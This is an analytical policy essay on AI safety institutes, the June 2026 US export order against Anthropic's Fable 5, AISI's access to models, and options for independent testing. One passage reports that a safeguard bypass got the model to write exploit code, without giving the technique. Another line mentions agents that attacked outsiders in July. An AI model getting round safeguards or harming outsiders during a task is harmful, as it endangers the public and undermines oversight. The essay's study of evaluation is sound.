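The totals combine state and private testers, so they don't show whether companies listen more to a government. The system cards that Transformer compared in July 2026 don't show this either. They listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, but both are state bodies with voluntary access to models, so public status alone can't explain the difference.

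### The export controls of June 2026

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system. Otherwise, a developer could train and release such a system before officials knew it existed. In June 2026, by contrast, the American government had an institute that could assess the model in question, but apparently made its decision largely without the institute.

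On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

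On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employs. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The department used its export powers in a new way by treating an AI model as a controlled item and access to the model as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* sets out the legal basis.

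The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was in effect arguing that the added risk was close to zero.

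Accounts of why officials acted come mostly from unnamed people:

- Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the administration on 11 June, and senior officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is Politico's account, as retold in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.
- Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean company that they suspected of having ties to China. Two White House officials told this to The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, but a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name.
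- Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to one source in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic denied anyone had raised the Chinese group with it, and that many of the people giving accounts had a stake in the matter. If the reports are right, the dispute was partly about who had the model, which no capability test could have settled.

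Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, in which CAISI played only a minor part. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban, and its director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

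Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, CAISI's evidence about the old safeguards weighed against the ban. But the public has only Anthropic's account, because officials told CAISI that same month to stop publishing assessments.

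The episode makes the fourth premise look incomplete. A government does need to be able to assess models, but the assessment can't improve a decision if officials are free to ignore it. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would give CAISI's results a definite place in the decision, which they lacked in June.

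### How AISI lost and regained access

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test whatever an ordinary customer could buy, without special access to companies' models. The institutes have since come to rely on access to models before release, and for a while this worked well for Britain. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

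Less than three months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost all its early access.

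Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, unless American testers had finished first.

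An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had spent several weeks in talks with the US government and developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (ANI's *Build machines that serve us*). Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a resumption of testing after an American block, but Narayan did not describe it that way. The only model he named came from a company that was not mentioned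 in the reported request. His speech confirms that AISI again had early access to at least some leading models, but does not give the terms.

A state body can therefore get good access, but a foreign government may be able to take it away. AISI could still test American models once they went on sale, as Whittlestone and Clark originally intended. That would be too late to influence the release, and AISI would probably have to test the models with their safeguards switched on. Britain could pass a law requiring testing before a model goes on sale there, but an American developer might then launch later in Britain, or not at all. The problem is worse for smaller countries, which have less to offer developers.

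### Other bodies that could do the work

| Tester | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute, such as AISI | Independent of developers, but not of ministers | Strong on testing; borrows knowledge of weapons | Voluntary | None |
| Third-party evaluator, such as METR | Depends on its funding | Strong on testing; usually lacks classified knowledge | By invitation | Publicity, if its agreement allows |
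| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer hires it | Depends on the firm | Set by agreement with the developer | None; it reports to the board |
| Licensed verification body | A public body can oversee it, even if developers pay | The licence can set a minimum | Can be a condition of the scheme | Depends on the law |
| Federally funded research centre | No money from developers; works for government | Strong on hacking and defence | Through a government agency | Advises the agency |
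| Security agency, such as the NSA | Independent of developers; has its own security aims | Strongest on secrets | Voluntary under the June 2026 order | Decides which models are "covered" |
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Has legal duties, but still faces political pressure | Must build or hire it | By law | Orders and fines |

METR and similar evaluators can move faster than a government, but they depend on the developers' goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outside testers have no uniform rules and may face conflicts of interest. METR has run trials in which its staff work inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what the public might learn from such work. At one extreme, the public would learn nothing, not even that the work took place. Amodei has proposed letting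 developers remove commercially sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This rule could be difficult to apply, since a sufficiently unfavourable finding is also commercially sensitive.

Access doesn't guarantee useful results either (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An evaluator who can interview any employee may still learn little if the available tests are poor.

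In the United States, the main official plan now relies on auditors that developers hire. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. President Trump called its approach "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

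The White House announced dates for these steps on 3 December, according to CNA (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

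The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. OpenAI and AISI would both have benefited from such an audit before their agents attacked outsiders in July. But it doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a company could have excellent controls and still not know how capable its model is. An auditor that wants to keep a client also has a reason to be lenient, and the Accord has no penalties for a company that ignores unfavorable findings.

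Licensing is one way to reduce that conflict. Under the scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a public body would designate and oversee private verifiers. A company would have to document how it dealt with a problem, and the verifier would retest the model to check that the fix worked and had not caused related faults. Both the company and the public body would receive the full report. This would fill much of the gap the Belfer Center found, because someone outside the company would know whether each problem had been fixed. California has passed laws on validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits.

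Verifiers still need a competent overseer to decide which tests are good enough and notice when a verifier is too lenient, so a country that chose licensing might need an institute anyway. The draft Great American AI Act would give this job to CAISI.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as a check on the National Security Agency (NSA). Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The centres already have secure buildings and staff who work with security agencies, and they take no money from developers. But the government would pay them and keep the final decision, so they would be a better check on technical errors than on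 political ones.

Of these bodies, only a regulator can require access to a model. The EU's AI Office has that power, but it also needs people who can judge what it receives. Leicht suggests that institutes or civil society groups should hire evaluation companies and direct their work, so that the companies no longer campaign for rules that would create demand for their own services. A regulator could also hire evaluation companies, but it would still need some technical staff of its own to judge whether the tests were worth buying.

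### Approval without control

Some critics think the institutes make matters worse. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing for dangerous abilities makes sense only if the law forbids companies from deploying models that have them. Its author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or restricted. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is only a partial exception, because it was ordered after a warning from another company rather than a formal evaluation.

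Voluntary testing can also help a developer defend its product. When Anthropic objected to the export controls, it cited the hours that the US government and AISI had spent testing Fable's safeguards. That was a fair description of the evidence, but many readers would take it as official approval. AISI has said that the science is too young for evaluations to certify a model as safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that evaluations are useful but can't determine safety on their own (UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*).

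Members of the British parliament have made the same complaint. On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law (Westminster Brief). Enforcement can punish offenders and deter others, but it comes after the images have been made.

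Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that lawmakers need evidence to write sensible rules, and that a developer is more likely to share an unreleased model with an institute that cooperates with it than with one that can prosecute it. AISI's work on jailbreaks supports this, because developers gave the institute unusual access and received useful findings in return. This defence gets weaker the longer governments collect evidence without writing rules.

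The Grok case also raises the question of which harms an institute should study. The harms Whittlestone and Clark gave as examples in 2021 were mostly facial recognition, faked videos, biased systems, and recommendations that radicalise people. The British government has since told AISI not to work on bias, and the American order of June 2026 covers only hacking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

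A small institute can't study everything, so it makes sense to start with dangers that could kill many people and that take unusual expertise to assess. Existing regulators are meant to cover the other harms, but a broadcasting or employment regulator may have nobody who can test a general-purpose model. An institute could lend such regulators its tools and staff without taking over their work, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

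An institute also needs oversight. In September 2026 Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). This matters less than the July incident, but Parliament needs to be able to meet the institute in order to supervise it.

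### The conditions each side thinks decisive

People who think voluntary testing gives false reassurance want legal powers first. *The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for employees who report problems. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that dangerous models should be illegal because a bad test result otherwise has no consequences. Developers have generally preferred more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when that is. Anthropic now accepts that a government should be able to block a model, provided the law sets out how.

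CAISI's supporters in Congress want first to secure its legal existence and increase its budget. Transformer doubts that money alone would be enough, since officials could still ignore CAISI even if it had AISI's budget. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* recommends a wider range of funders for private evaluators, so that no developer or charity has too much influence over them.

Others think publication matters most. In September 2026 a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for testing frontier models, arguing that Congress needs to see it before it can write good law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Developers and security officials want to withhold details that would help attackers or competitors. Both sides could accept a rule that protects those details but requires the institute to publish its overall conclusion and the developer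 to say what it did in response.
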